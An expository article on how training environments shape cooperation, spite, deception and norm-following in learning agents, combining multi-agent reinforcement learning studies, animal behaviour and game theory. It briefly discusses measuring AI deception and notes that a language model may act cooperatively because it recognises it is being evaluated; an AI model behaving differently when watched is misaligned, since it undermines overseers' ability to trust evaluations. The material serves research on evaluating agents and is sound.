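# How Social and Ecological Training Environments Shape the Values of Learning Agents

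## Agents, environments and what it means to acquire a value

A learning agent is anything that changes how it acts in response to the results of its actions, such as a child, a crow or a computer program that plays a game. Most learning agents learn among others, and what they become depends partly on how those others behave, how plentiful resources are, and which actions bring success or punishment. For example, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained pairs of programs to gather apples on a grid. The programs were rewarded only for apples, but each could also fire a beam that temporarily removed the other from the game. They learned to shoot more often when apples grew back slowly or when a hit removed the rival for longer.

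The programs from the poor orchard fired beams at their rivals, although nobody had rewarded them for shooting. They may be aggressive, but the record of beams fired can't show whether they are. An agent that likes driving rivals off would leave the same record as one that cares only about apples and has found a good way to get them. We need some vocabulary and a test to distinguish these two agents.

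### Agents, policies and rewards

Researchers in machine learning usually describe such a world as a Markov game. At every step the game is in some state, each agent observes part of that state and picks an action, and the actions together settle (with some chance thrown in) the next state and a number for each agent, its *reward*. A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, by which an agent turns what it observes into actions. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error so as to increase

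V = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

the expected total of the rewards r over time. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Leibo and colleagues set it at 0.99 by default, so that an apple a hundred steps away was worth a little over a third of an apple now.

The *environment* is everything the policy has to deal with: the map, the rules, the reward scheme, and the other agents. The other agents are learning too, so a tactic that works today may fail a thousand games later even if the map hasn't changed.

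Reward is the number that training pushes an agent to increase, but the agent need not come to want it. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay, Alex Turner imagines a person who presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led up to it, which were probably about rubbish and bins rather than the button.

### Selection and learning

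An environment can shape agents through *selection* or *learning*. In selection, some variants leave more copies of themselves than others, so after many generations the population descends from those that did well, even if no individual ever changed. In learning, an individual's own experience alters what it does next.

Deception can look similar whether it evolved, was learned or is intended. The beetle daisy has learned nothing, but its spots resemble female bee flies, and males looking for a mate pollinate it. *Catch me if you can*, a study of dodging in wild mice, sets out a ranking of deception by the behavioural scientist Robert Mitchell. The daisy is at the bottom because it shows its spots whatever happens. Above it are inborn reactions to a particular stimulus, such as a mouse freezing at the smell of a predator, then tricks that an animal learns because they have been rewarded,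 and at the top, acts that an animal performs in order to deceive. Selection can account for the daisy and the freezing mouse. The learned trick requires a history of reward in one animal's life, but no intention to mislead.

Engineers can run both processes at once. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, kept a population of fifty agents and drew five at a time to play games about shared apples. Each agent learned from the sum

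total reward = apples and penalties from the game + u(f),

where f describes how every player has been doing lately, or expects to do soon, and u is a very small neural network that turns this into an inner reward. While an agent learned, u stayed fixed. On a slower timescale evolution altered u, and only the rewards of the game itself counted towards fitness. An agent could thus learn to act on its companions' fortunes because an ancestor with that inclination had ended up with more apples. The separation was not perfectly clean. Copies inherited the trained policy as well, so that, unlike animals, they were born with what their parents had learned.

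Evidence about species mostly concerns selection, and evidence about neural networks mostly concerns learning, so a finding about one does not automatically apply to the other. An especially important difference is that selection is inherently competitive. A variant spreads by leaving more copies than its rivals, so harming a rival can help it spread even when the attacker gains no food. An agent that learns from a count of its own apples, by contrast, gains from a rival's loss only if it ends up with more apples. Designers can reintroduce competition through *relative scoring*, which means selecting or rewarding agents for doing better than others rather than for how well they do. Relative scoring is a feature of the environment, however, and its presence does not establish that the agent has acquired *spite*, a preference for frustrating what others want, held for its own sake.

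### Social and ecological complexity

*Social complexity* means the demands that other agents create through their number and variety, repeated dealings, alliances, and conflicts of interest. Biologists long used group size as a convenient but rather poor measure of it, since an animal in a large herd may treat all its companions alike. Moscovice, Sueur and Aureli (2020), in *How socio-ecological factors influence the differentiation of social relationships*, instead count how many distinct relationships each individual maintains. *Higher social tolerance is associated with more complex facial behavior in macaques* adds predictability, since partners are more demanding when they are harder to predict, for instance when the dominance hierarchy is unstable.

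The designer of a training environment chooses how many partners an agent meets and how varied they are. In *self-play* the partners are copies or earlier versions of the agent itself, which gives about the least variety possible. The designer also decides whether agents meet once or repeatedly, whether they can recognise each other, whether they can exchange messages, and who meets whom. Wang and colleagues either drew players at random or ranked them by how cooperative they had recently been and grouped neighbours in the ranking. Grouping by rank produces *assortment*, meaning that agents of one type meet their own type more often than they would by chance. In the same study, agents could punish each other by tagging, which reduced the tagger's reward by 1 and the target's by 50.

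*Ecological complexity* means the demands of the non-social world: scarcity, variability, hidden dangers, and food or tasks that are hard to master. *The Social Relevance of Numbers*, a review of counting in animals, lists unpredictable resources, complicated habitats, predators, and food that an animal must extract from a shell or a hole. Variability matters as well as scarcity, because a fixed routine may be enough in a desert that is harsh but never changes. According to the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's environmental complexity thesis, discussed in *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?*, cognition exists to let organisms cope with a varied world. A simulation can represent these demands through settings for how fast food regrows, how much that rate fluctuates, how far an agent can see, how many steps a meal takes, and whether some of the food is poisonous.

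The two kinds of complexity are hard to vary separately. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) built simulated orchards in which apples regrow faster when more apples remain nearby and never regrow in a stripped patch. A lone agent learned to harvest sustainably. A group under the same regrowth rule did well at first, while its members wandered at random, but then became so good at finding apples that it emptied the orchard. At the low point, its members collected less than half of what they had collected while wandering at random. Scarcity had become a social problem because the agents all ate the same apples, so an agent that held back only left more for the rest. If each agent had eaten a different fruit, each would have faced the same problem as the lone agent.

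The physical environment can affect how agents interact. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of test games for multi-agent learning, includes an orchard divided into rooms that a single player can defend, which turns one hard group problem into several easy solitary ones. Moscovice and colleagues compare two closely related species of squirrel monkey with similar diets and group sizes. In one species, the females feed from small patches that are not worth defending, and they treat each other much alike. In the other, they feed from larger patches, form coalitions to defend them, and have far more differentiated relationships. To attribute a disposition to social life rather than ecology, a researcher therefore has to hold one of them constant, for example by running the same orchard with one agent and then with twelve.

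### Social dilemmas

Much of the conflict between agents has the form of a *social dilemma*: a situation in which each agent gains by defecting, from greed or from fear, though all do better if all cooperate. In the simplest version two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both receive R (the reward) if both cooperate and P (the punishment) if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives T (the temptation) and the cooperator S (the sucker's payoff). Leibo and colleagues, following earlier work on learning in such games, call the game a social dilemma when

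- R > P and R > S;
- 2R > T + S;
- T > R (greed), or P > S (fear), or both.

The condition 2R > T + S rules out games in which the players would do better by taking turns at exploiting each other. Three classic games satisfy the list:

| Game | R | T | P | S | Reason to defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | greed and fear |
| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | greed |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | fear |

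Which remedy can work depends on why a player defects. In Stag Hunt, a player who is sure the other will cooperate has no motive to defect, because cooperating yields 4 and defecting only 3. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player with the same assurance still has a motive to defect, because defecting yields 4 instead of 3.

No single action in the orchard game counts as cooperating, so Leibo and colleagues classified policies by how often an agent fires its beam, using two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperative, those above the higher one as defecting, and those in between as neither. They then played sampled policies against each other and averaged the returns to get the payoffs R, T, P and S. The method is sound within limits, but researchers have to choose the behaviour and the thresholds, and a different choice could yield a different game.

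### Measuring cooperation, deception and norm-following

All three words suggest intent in ordinary speech. Researchers have to start from effects to measure what the words describe in monkeys, neural networks and people alike.

*Cooperation* is acting so that one's partners end up better off than they would if one defected. One can measure this directly by keeping the partners fixed, replacing the agent's policy with a defecting one, and seeing how far the partners' returns fall. Measures for the whole group are less trustworthy. Perolat and colleagues track four: efficiency (the rewards of all players per step), equality (one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality), sustainability (how late in the game, on average, agents collect their rewards) and peace (the share of time agents are not tagged out). In their simulated orchard, efficiency and sustainability eventually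 recovered while peace declined. The agents had learned to shoot each other, which left fewer of them picking apples, and an observer with only the harvest figures would have mistaken this for restraint.

Cooperation and competitiveness are also separate tendencies. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) has separate scales for the preference for joint outcomes, the preference for relative advantage, altruism and twenty-five other tendencies. A good team player may score high on both of the first two scales, while someone content to be alone may score low on both.

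*Functional deception* is behaviour that benefits the sender by misleading a receiver, whatever the sender intends. *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?* lists three criteria used in the study of animal behaviour: the signal belongs to the sender's normal repertoire, the sender uses it out of context so that the receiver is likely to misread it, and the receiver's usual response benefits the sender. An alarm call given when no predator is near would qualify if the other animals fled and the caller got the food. Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to machines in *AI Deception*. In their definition, the receiver forms a belief that conflicts with the sender's own and acts sensibly on it, which gives the sender an actual or potential benefit. Because the sender must benefit, this definition excludes a language model's ordinary factual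 mistakes.

A single incident can still mislead the investigator. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a program that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit to the trade. A quarter of the time it trades and conceals the trade, though nothing in it is aimed at anyone's beliefs. An investigator can test for deception by comparing how often the program denies trades it made, which protects its gains, with how often it confesses to trades it never made, which protects nothing. If the two rates are equal, the program is merely unreliable. The useful measure is how much more often the misleading signal appears when it benefits the program.

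A *norm* is a shared classification of acts as acceptable or punishable, upheld by the group, and a *sanction* is a penalty that one agent imposes on another for breaking a norm. To measure norm-following, an observer finds out which acts the group punishes, counts how often an agent commits them, and counts again where nobody can punish the agent. The second count helps distinguish an agent that complies to escape the consequences from one that complies without any such calculation. *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's proposal for what to evaluate in AI agents, draws this distinction. Following a norm can also be uncooperative, as when a member of a band whose norm is to raid the neighbours takes part in a raid.

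### Behaviour, disposition and value

Behaviour is what an agent does on a particular occasion. A *disposition* is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations. It differs from a capability, since an agent may be able to bluff but rarely do it. A *value* is a disposition that guides choice for its own sake and persists in new situations where it no longer earns reward. A value need not be admirable or conscious, so spite would count.

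Suppose that two agents, a trader and a giver, each forage beside a partner. Sharing part of a find leaves an agent 1 unit worse off and a hungry partner 3 units better off. In training, every partner returns the favour the next day, so each exchange leaves the agent 2 units ahead, and both agents learn to share every time. Their behaviour and rewards are identical, so reward alone cannot lead training to favour one over the other. If each is then placed beside a partner that is visibly about to leave for good, the trader keeps its food, while the giver shares and ends up 1 unit worse off.

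That is suggestive but not conclusive, because the giver may never have learned to notice whether a partner is leaving. It may drop food whenever it sees anyone. The test should therefore also change the task and use strangers that look and act unlike the training partners. For example, the partner could be placed behind a gate that only the agent can hold open, which takes time. A habit of dropping food would not help there, so an agent that holds the gate for a stranger who can do nothing in return has something broader than that habit.

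The test for a value is therefore whether the agent still acts on it with new partners, in new tasks, and when the incentive is gone. A disposition that passes only part of this test is narrower than a value, and where it fails suggests what it is. For example, an agent that shares only with familiar partners may be loyal to them, while one that stops sharing when it is no longer repaid looks like it is trading.

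Experimenters should switch off learning during the test, or the agent will adapt to the new payoffs and the result will measure how fast it learns. The agent must be able to tell that the incentive is gone. It must also be competent at the new task, which experimenters can check by rewarding it for that task in a separate trial. Otherwise, a lack of skill will look like indifference. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns of the reverse error, in which an agent looks cooperative because it lacks the strategic skill to defect.

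Parts of the test are already in use. Some scenarios in *Melting Pot 2.0* place a few trained agents as visitors among players they have never met. The closest model for the rest is an experiment on solitary agents, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026). Brown and Young trained agents to reach an object of a certain shape and colour in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained most of them again on a second goal object. They then put each of 108 agents into mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object it went for. Nothing in training had settled these choices, but a single ranking for each agent predicted its favoured object in about 90 per cent of the held-out pairs. Features that only the first goal had still attracted the agents after the second stage, even though those features earned no reward in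 that stage.

A maze task with objects is very different from food-sharing, but the result makes it reasonable to look for persistence and expect to measure it. However, the agents often carried only part of the goal into new mazes, usually its shape more than its colour. An agent that learned to share might likewise make its sharing depend on some incidental feature of its training partners, which is another reason to vary them.

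No set of trials can quite establish that an agent does something for its own sake, because each trial removes only a payoff that somebody thought of. The strength of a claim that an agent values sharing therefore depends on how thoroughly researchers have looked for other reasons it might have had. The giver at the gate may still be trying to impress onlookers who will deal with it later, and a language model may share because it has recognised that it is being evaluated. The Cooperative AI Foundation counts the second possibility among the main weaknesses of testing by simulated games.

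## Theory: which rules of interaction make cooperation, spite and deceit pay

Game theory can show which behaviour an environment rewards before anyone trains an agent in it. In the earlier example of two foragers, one who helps loses 1 and gives the partner 3. If both help, each gains 2, and if neither does, each gets 0. If only one helps, the helper loses 1 and the other gains 3. In the notation for social dilemmas, R = 2, T = 3, P = 0 and S = −1, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, writes the same game with a cost c and a benefit b. For other values of c and b, the thresholds of 1/3 below become c/b.

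In a single meeting, an agent's payoff is 1 higher if it refuses to help, whatever its partner does. Helping can be advantageous only if the environment returns help to the helper or directs it towards other helpers.

### Repetition, reputation and the choice of partners

Suppose that after every round, the same two agents meet again with probability w. One of them plays *tit-for-tat*, which means it helps at the first meeting and then copies its partner's previous move. If the partner refuses once and then goes back to helping, it saves 1 now but loses help worth 3 in the next round, if there is one. Refusing therefore gains nothing when 3w ≥ 1, or w ≥ 1/3.

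Refusing for ever leads to the same threshold. A permanent refuser takes 3 in the first round and nothing later, while two steady helpers can each expect

2 + 2w + 2w² + … = 2/(1 − w),

which is at least 3 when w ≥ 1/3.

This shows that cooperation can last once it exists, but not that it will begin. Among agents that always refuse, a lone tit-for-tat player loses 1 to each new partner and gets nothing back. Even if half the population plays tit-for-tat and the other half always refuses, tit-for-tat earns more than always refusing only when w is above 1/2.

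A single mistake can also set two tit-for-tat players retaliating against each other for a long time. A more generous version can break the cycle by sometimes helping after a refusal. But if it forgives two refusals in three, then in a long relationship a partner who always refuses receives help worth 3 in about two-thirds of rounds. That averages 2 per round, the same as an honest helper earns. If it forgives more often, refusing earns more than helping.

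Reputation can sustain cooperation without repeated meetings. Suppose each pair of agents meets only once, and an agent knows its partner's record with probability q. Helpers turn away known refusers and help everyone else. Among such agents, a lone refuser collects 3(1 − q) per meeting on average, against 2 for a helper, so refusing brings no advantage when q ≥ 1/3. Observers must also be able to distinguish an agent that turned away a refuser from one that refuses everybody, or helpers will get bad reputations for turning away refusers.

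Agents that can choose their partners have a simpler remedy because they can leave a refuser. The refuser then earns 3 once and spends some rounds looking for a new partner. If the search takes one round, it earns 3 over two rounds, while a steady helper earns 4. But if another uninformed partner is always available, the refuser earns 3 every round, and the freedom to leave does not protect helpers.

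### Assortment

Agents that meet once and know nothing about each other can still do well by helping if helpers tend to meet helpers. Let an agent meet its own type for certain with probability r, and otherwise meet a random member of a population in which a share p are helpers. A helper always pays 1, and it receives help with probability r + (1 − r)p. A refuser pays nothing and receives help with probability (1 − r)p. The helper's advantage is

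3[r + (1 − r)p] − 1 − 3(1 − r)p = 3r − 1,

which is positive when r > 1/3.

The share p has dropped out, so under these assumptions helping can spread even when helpers are rare. A little assortment can also start reciprocity, which repetition then sustains. If w = 0.9, tit-for-tat players can invade a population of refusers once slightly more than one in 21 of their meetings is with each other.

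The biologist W. D. Hamilton formulated the rule r > c/b for relatives, and it is now called Hamilton's rule. *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation* defines r for relatives as the probability that the helper and the recipient carry the same gene by descent. Suppose the benefit b is three times the cost c. For full siblings r is 1/2, so the return is 1.5 times the cost and a gene for helping spreads. For cousins r is 1/8, so the return is only 0.375 times the cost and the gene does not spread.

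Assortment can come from geography as well as from kinship or the grouping by rank that Wang and colleagues used. Agents that interact only with their neighbours and copy successful ones tend to form clusters of helpers. In simple models of such networks, helping spreads if b/c is greater than the number of neighbours. If b/c is 3, helpers can take over a ring, where each agent has two neighbours, but not a grid where each has four.

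### Relative scoring

Now give the agents a second option: an agent can pay 1 to cost one rival 3. If it cares only about its own total, this is a pure loss. Suppose, though, that the designer scores each agent by its own payoff minus the average payoff of the others in a group of n. The attacker's payoff falls by 1 and the average of the others falls by 3/(n − 1), so its score changes by

3/(n − 1) − 1.

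This is positive when n is less than 4. In a pair the attacker gains 2, in a group of three it gains 0.5, and in a group of four it breaks even. The cut-off is the same if we subtract the average of the whole group, including the attacker.

Relative scoring also makes helping dearer. The helper still pays 1, and it now raises the average against which the designer measures it, so the full cost is 1 + 3/(n − 1). Receiving help is worth slightly more than before, 3 + 1/(n − 1), because the partner has paid for it. If two members of the group meet repeatedly and the rest do not react to what they do, dividing the cost by the benefit gives the chance of meeting again that they need in order to sustain helping:

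w ≥ (n + 2)/(3n − 2).

| Group size | Gain in score from attacking | Cost in score of helping | Chance of meeting again needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | +0.5 | 2.5 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 0.60 |
| 10 | −0.67 | 1.33 | 0.43 |
| Very large | −1 | 1 | 0.33 |

With two players the required chance is 1, which is impossible in any game that ends. This is because relative scoring makes the game *zero-sum*: whatever one player gains, the other loses. Each agent scores 0 if both help or both refuse, but an agent that refuses while its partner helps scores 4. The partner can retaliate by refusing or attacking, but an agent that refuses and attacks in every round never scores below 0, which is what lasting cooperation would give it. Agents therefore lose nothing in future rounds by refusing to cooperate, so repetition can't sustain cooperation. Two agents that attack each other in every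 round lose 4 apiece, and two that help each other gain 2 apiece, but under relative scoring every agent scores 0 in both cases.

In larger groups the scores still add up to zero, but some members can gain together at the expense of others. If two agents in a group of three help each other, each scores 1 and the outsider scores −2. Relative scoring may therefore produce loyal alliances as well as general hostility.

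In natural selection, an individual's success depends on how well it does relative to everyone competing for the same places in the next generation. In a large population with wide competition, harming one rival barely lowers the competitors' average, so attacks are rarely worthwhile. They become worthwhile when a few neighbours compete only with each other. A designer who ranks agents within small groups recreates that situation, whatever the agents' preferences, unless the tournament rules prevent it.

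### Honest signals, silence and deceit

So far every agent has known what its help is worth. Suppose instead that a quarter of partners are hungry, and only the partner knows whether it is. The donor loses 1 by helping, while a hungry partner gains 3 and a well-fed one gains 1. Donor and partner each count the other's gains and losses at half weight, as full siblings do under Hamilton's rule. The donor then gains 0.5 overall by helping a hungry partner (half of 3, minus 1) and loses 0.5 by helping a well-fed one. The well-fed partner still wants the help, because it gains 0.5 overall (1, minus half of the donor's loss of 1).

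If partners lose nothing by begging, even well-fed ones have a reason to beg. As long as fewer than a third of the well-fed beg, a donor still gains on average by answering every call. The liars therefore get help, which encourages more lying. Past that point, the donor does better to ignore all calls. The hungry then get nothing, although both they and the donor would have gained from an honest call.

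Economists call a message *cheap talk* if nobody can verify it and sending it doesn't directly affect the sender's payoff. Crawford and Sobel's standard analysis, *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), models a sender that knows some quantity and a receiver that acts on the sender's message. In equilibrium, the sender reports only which of several ranges the quantity falls in, and more similar preferences allow a more informative message. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and corrected errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, and the theorem still holds.

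A small example shows where the ranges come from. Hunger is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The donor wants to give exactly as much food as the partner's hunger calls for, while the partner always wants 0.1 more. Each dislikes a gap between the amount given and the amount it wants in proportion to the square of that gap. Exact reports cannot work, because a trusted partner would add 0.1 and the donor would learn to subtract it. But the partner can still communicate with two vague messages, "a little" for hunger below 0.3 and "a lot" for hunger above it. The donor responds to each message by giving the middle of its range, 0.15 or 0.65. A partner whose hunger is exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is halfway between those amounts, so it is indifferent between the messages. Hungrier partners prefer to say "a lot" and less hungry ones prefer to say "a little". If the partner wanted only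 0.01 more than the donor wanted to give, up to seven ranges would be possible. If it wanted at least 0.25 more, no message would carry any information.

Nobody is fooled in such an equilibrium, because the receiver already allows for the sender's motives, but conflicting interests make the messages vague. Functional deception requires a receiver that has not yet adapted to the sender, or one that meets enough honest senders to make trust worthwhile. Both are likely while agents are still learning.

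Honest begging can survive under several conditions:

- *Shared interests.* If help were worth only 0.4 to a well-fed partner, its half share of the donor's cost, 0.5, would outweigh the benefit. It would keep quiet of its own accord, and a free call would be believable.
- *Costly signals.* A hungry partner gains 2.5 from help, after its share of the donor's cost, and a well-fed one gains 0.5. If calling costs anything between those amounts, only the hungry will call. With a cost of 1 they keep 1.5 and lose the rest to being believed.
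- *Repeated dealings.* Let the donor never again trust a partner that it has caught lying. A lie gains 0.5 today and forfeits help worth 2.5 in a quarter of future rounds. If the donor always finds out, honesty pays when the chance of meeting again is at least 0.44. If it finds out only half the time, the chance must be at least 0.62.

Deterring false signals doesn't require penalizing honest ones. A penalty of more than 0.5 on false calls alone would deter the well-fed. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with older models in which a sender can withhold information but can't lie. If the hungry can show an empty store, a donor may reasonably treat a partner that shows nothing as well-fed.

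When interests are opposed, a sender often does best by staying silent. An agent that has found only enough food for itself gains nothing by announcing it. Under two-player relative scoring, any message that helped the receiver would harm the sender by the same amount, so the sender has no reason to inform the receiver, and the receiver has no reason to believe the message. The sender may also have to suppress involuntary cues, as robots in evolution experiments have done with lights that revealed where food was.

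### Punishment and the rules it can sustain

Reciprocity works between two agents because refusing to help harms the one that provoked the refusal, but in a group, withdrawing help harms everyone. Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, report that in models of the repeated many-player Prisoner's Dilemma, selection is unlikely to favour cooperation in groups of more than about ten unless the members are close relatives. Sanctions avoid this problem because they can target individual offenders.

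Five agents each decide whether to pay 1 into a pool, which triples the money and splits it equally, so each contribution returns 0.6 to every agent. If all contribute, each gains 2, but any one of them would be 0.4 better off keeping its money. If each of the other four pays 1 to impose a cost of 3 on an agent that doesn't contribute, that agent saves 0.4 but loses 12, so it would do better to contribute.

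That comparison does not depend on whether the contribution is useful. The same four punishers could enforce any rule if obeying it lowered a member's payoff by less than 12, such as wearing a hat or throwing away food. Boyd and Richerson (1992) put this result in their title, *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*. *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* gives food taboos, clothing customs and female genital cutting as examples of what punishment can stabilise within a group. According to that review, competition between groups favours useful norms over the rest, and it can operate through imitation and migration as well as war. A lone group does not face this competition, and how often its members punish each other is not evidence that their norms benefit them.

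Punishing also lowers the four punishers' own payoffs. A member that contributes but leaves punishing to others avoids that loss and gets the same benefit from the pool. Economists call such a member a *second-order free rider*. If these free riders prosper, punishers disappear and defectors return.

Boyd and Richerson's answer was to have punishers also punish members that contribute but fail to punish. A member that shirks then saves 1 but loses several times as much, and if everybody complies, punishment is hardly ever carried out. This is the version in which punishment can stabilise any behaviour. Its weakness is the assumption that contributors are punished for failing to punish. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* questions whether real people do this, and Henrich and Boyd regard an endless chain of punishers of non-punishers as "a mathematical trick".

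Henrich and Boyd replace the endless chain with conformity. People in their model copy those who earn the most, but they also give some weight, α, to copying whatever is common. Conformity could sustain cooperation without punishment only if α were above 0.5, and in a society that conformist no new practice could ever spread. Sustaining punishment takes far less. If nearly everyone contributes, the only offences are accidents, so a member that shirks saves very little, and even a weak pull towards the majority can outweigh the saving. The weight needed is roughly

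α ≈ e × (cost to the punisher) / (cost to the target),

where e is the rate of accidents. With accidents 3 per cent of the time and a sanction that costs the target three times what it costs the punisher, α need only be about 0.01. Punishing those who fail to punish requires less still, because the occasions for it are rarer. The argument explains how punishment lasts once most people practise it, but something else has to make it common.

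Punishers might benefit directly from punishing. In the group of five, a punisher who gives up 1 to sanction a defector recovers it once the reformed defector has contributed twice, since each contribution returns 0.6 to the punisher. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* argues for this mechanism, in which punishers gain by making free riders contribute. But the three bystanders receive the same 1.2 without giving up anything to punish, so the punisher gains overall yet ends up with less than they do. Under selection within the group, this return can therefore support some punishers but probably not a whole population of them.

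In other proposals, punishing harms the punisher less or benefits them more. The review *Punishment* notes that witnesses may later cooperate more with someone they have seen punish. In *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, Boyd, Gintis and Bowles let punishers act together, so that none has to take on a group of defectors alone. People in laboratory games also punish when nobody is watching and they will never meet the target again. In *Evolution of Strong Reciprocity*, Bowles and Gintis propose that many people are simply disposed to punish, even when this lowers their fitness relative to the rest of their group.

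A sanction deters defection only if agents who contribute escape it. This condition fails when agents in groups of two or three are scored relative to each other, because giving up 1 point to make another member lose 3 then improves an agent's score whatever the target has done. Agents would attack contributors and defectors alike, so the attacks would not deter defection.

Deception weakens sanctions in a different way. In *The evolution of deception*, Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues (2021) simulated a population of 100 agents that played in groups of five, with the same contribution of 1 and the same tripling. The shared good was knowledge, and deceivers contributed falsehoods while passing for honest contributors. Ordinary punishers left deceivers alone. Because this immunity was built into the model, the more informative result is that cooperation recovered when some agents gave up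 some of their payoff to investigate others and punished deception as well as open free-riding, case by case and without a central authority.

### What the models leave out: learning the strategies

All these calculations start with strategies such as tit-for-tat already in the population and compare what they earn. An agent in a training environment has to discover tit-for-tat, which means recognising a partner, remembering what it did and learning that refusing to cooperate now leads to losses later. The way agents change their behaviour can also alter the conclusions.

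Whether having fewer neighbours helps agents cooperate can depend on how they learn. *Population Structure Promotes the Evolution of Intuitive Cooperation and Inhibits Deliberation* (Mosleh and Rand, 2018) models 100 agents on a network who play a Prisoner's Dilemma with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 4. Some games are one-off and others are repeated, and an agent can give up some of its payoff to find out which kind it is in. The agents copy successful neighbours. Cooperation was easier to establish when agents had fewer neighbours, because cooperators could cluster. *Coevolution of cognition and cooperation in structured populations under reinforcement learning* (Mastrandrea, Boncinelli and Bilancini, 2023) uses the same game, but each agent learns by repeating what earned it the most in its own games. Cooperation still took over once repeated games were common enough, but agents with more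 neighbours cooperated more readily. Those with only two neighbours became cooperators by default only when over half of the games were repeated.

Mastrandrea and colleagues leave the reason open. Part of the reason may be that assortment gives helpers better neighbours, and imitation favours helping because it compares helpers with refusers across the network. A reinforcement learner compares only its own actions towards the neighbours it already has, and in a one-off game helping them lowers its payoff by 1 without changing how they behave. The learning rule may also matter, because an agent adjusts its behaviour only after trying both actions in the same round, and an agent with two neighbours has few chances to do that.

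Imitation isn't a safe assumption for people either. Human experiments seem to confirm the predicted threshold for cooperation on networks, but the participants did not copy their more successful neighbours as the models assume (Dercole, Della Rossa and Piccardi, 2019, *Direct reciprocity and model-predictive rationality explain network reciprocity over social ties*).

When agents learn from scratch, the order of events can determine whether they cooperate. Two untrained foragers act roughly at random, so neither helps in response to what the other did before. Each finds that helping lowers its own payoff by 1 and brings no help in return, even if w is 0.99. Both may learn to refuse before either has met a partner that reciprocates. After that, refusing is each forager's best reply, because the only partner it knows also refuses.

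## Theory: when a rewarded behaviour becomes a motive

If partners return every favour, a forager that helps in the hope of repayment earns the same as one that helps because it likes helping. We therefore cannot predict which of the two an environment will produce by comparing the payoffs of helping and refusing. To find out, economists have built models in which the preferences themselves evolve.

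### Preferences that others can see

Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari pioneered these models in 1992, and economists call the method the *indirect evolutionary approach*. Each agent does whatever best satisfies its own preferences, which may include a taste for fairness or revenge, but its success depends only on material payoffs. Preferences that lead to higher payoffs become more common, even if the agents that hold them never aim at those payoffs.

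Suppose a forager can raid a neighbour's store, so that the forager gains 2 and the neighbour loses 2. The neighbour can then retaliate, in which case it loses another 1 and the raider loses 3. Retaliation recovers nothing, so a neighbour that cares only about its own payoff won't retaliate, and a raider that knows this will raid. A vengeful neighbour retaliates anyway, which leaves the raider 1 worse off than if it had not raided. Raiders that can recognise vengeful neighbours therefore leave them alone. Vengeful neighbours lose nothing while the others lose 2, so the desire for revenge spreads. *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives* (Güth, 1995) uses this kind of reasoning to explain why agents might return harm that they can no longer prevent.

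If raiders can't tell vengeful neighbours from indifferent ones, vengefulness loses its advantage. When vengeful neighbours are rare, raiders attack everyone, and a vengeful victim loses 3 while an indifferent one loses 2. If a raider instead recognises its neighbour's type with probability v, a rare vengeful neighbour loses 3(1 − v) on average and an indifferent one loses 2, so vengefulness can spread only if v > 1/3.

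Other preferences can work as commitments in the same way. *Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2013) mentions the manager of a firm that competes with others by choosing how much to produce. If the manager's contract rewards sales as well as profits, the firm can earn more profit than if the contract rewarded profits alone. Rivals have to know about the contract, because the gain comes from them producing less in response.

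In 2007 Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya examined how the outcome depends on whether agents can observe each other's preferences. If preferences are hidden and partners meet at random, agents end up playing as if they cared only about their own payoffs, so everybody refuses to help in the one-off helping game. This outcome may be unstable if agents occasionally learn for certain what their partner prefers, even if this happens very rarely. The reason is that a rare type could help only the partners it has identified as its own type. It would do as well as everyone else with all other partners, and each time it helped, the helper would lose 1 and the partner, who is of the same type, would gain 3.

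*A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) showed that the quality of the signal matters as well as its frequency. If the signal reveals almost nothing about the partner's preferences, any outcome in which a lone deviant would do strictly worse remains stable, however often agents receive the signal. Universal refusal is such an outcome, because a rare helper acting on so weak a signal would mostly help agents that would not help in return.

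### A motive that matches the assortment

Helpful preferences can also evolve when nobody can see them, provided that like tends to meet like. Alger and Weibull measure this assortment with an index σ, which corresponds to r in the previous section: it is 0 for random matching and 1/2 for siblings. Write π(x, y) for the payoff from doing x while the partner does y. The preference that evolution favours is then to maximise

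(1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x),

with κ equal to σ. The first term is the agent's own payoff. The other is the payoff it would get if its partner did the same as it does. An agent with κ = 0 is selfish, and one with κ = 1 follows a version of Kant's rule to act only as one could want everybody to act. Alger and Weibull call κ the degree of morality.

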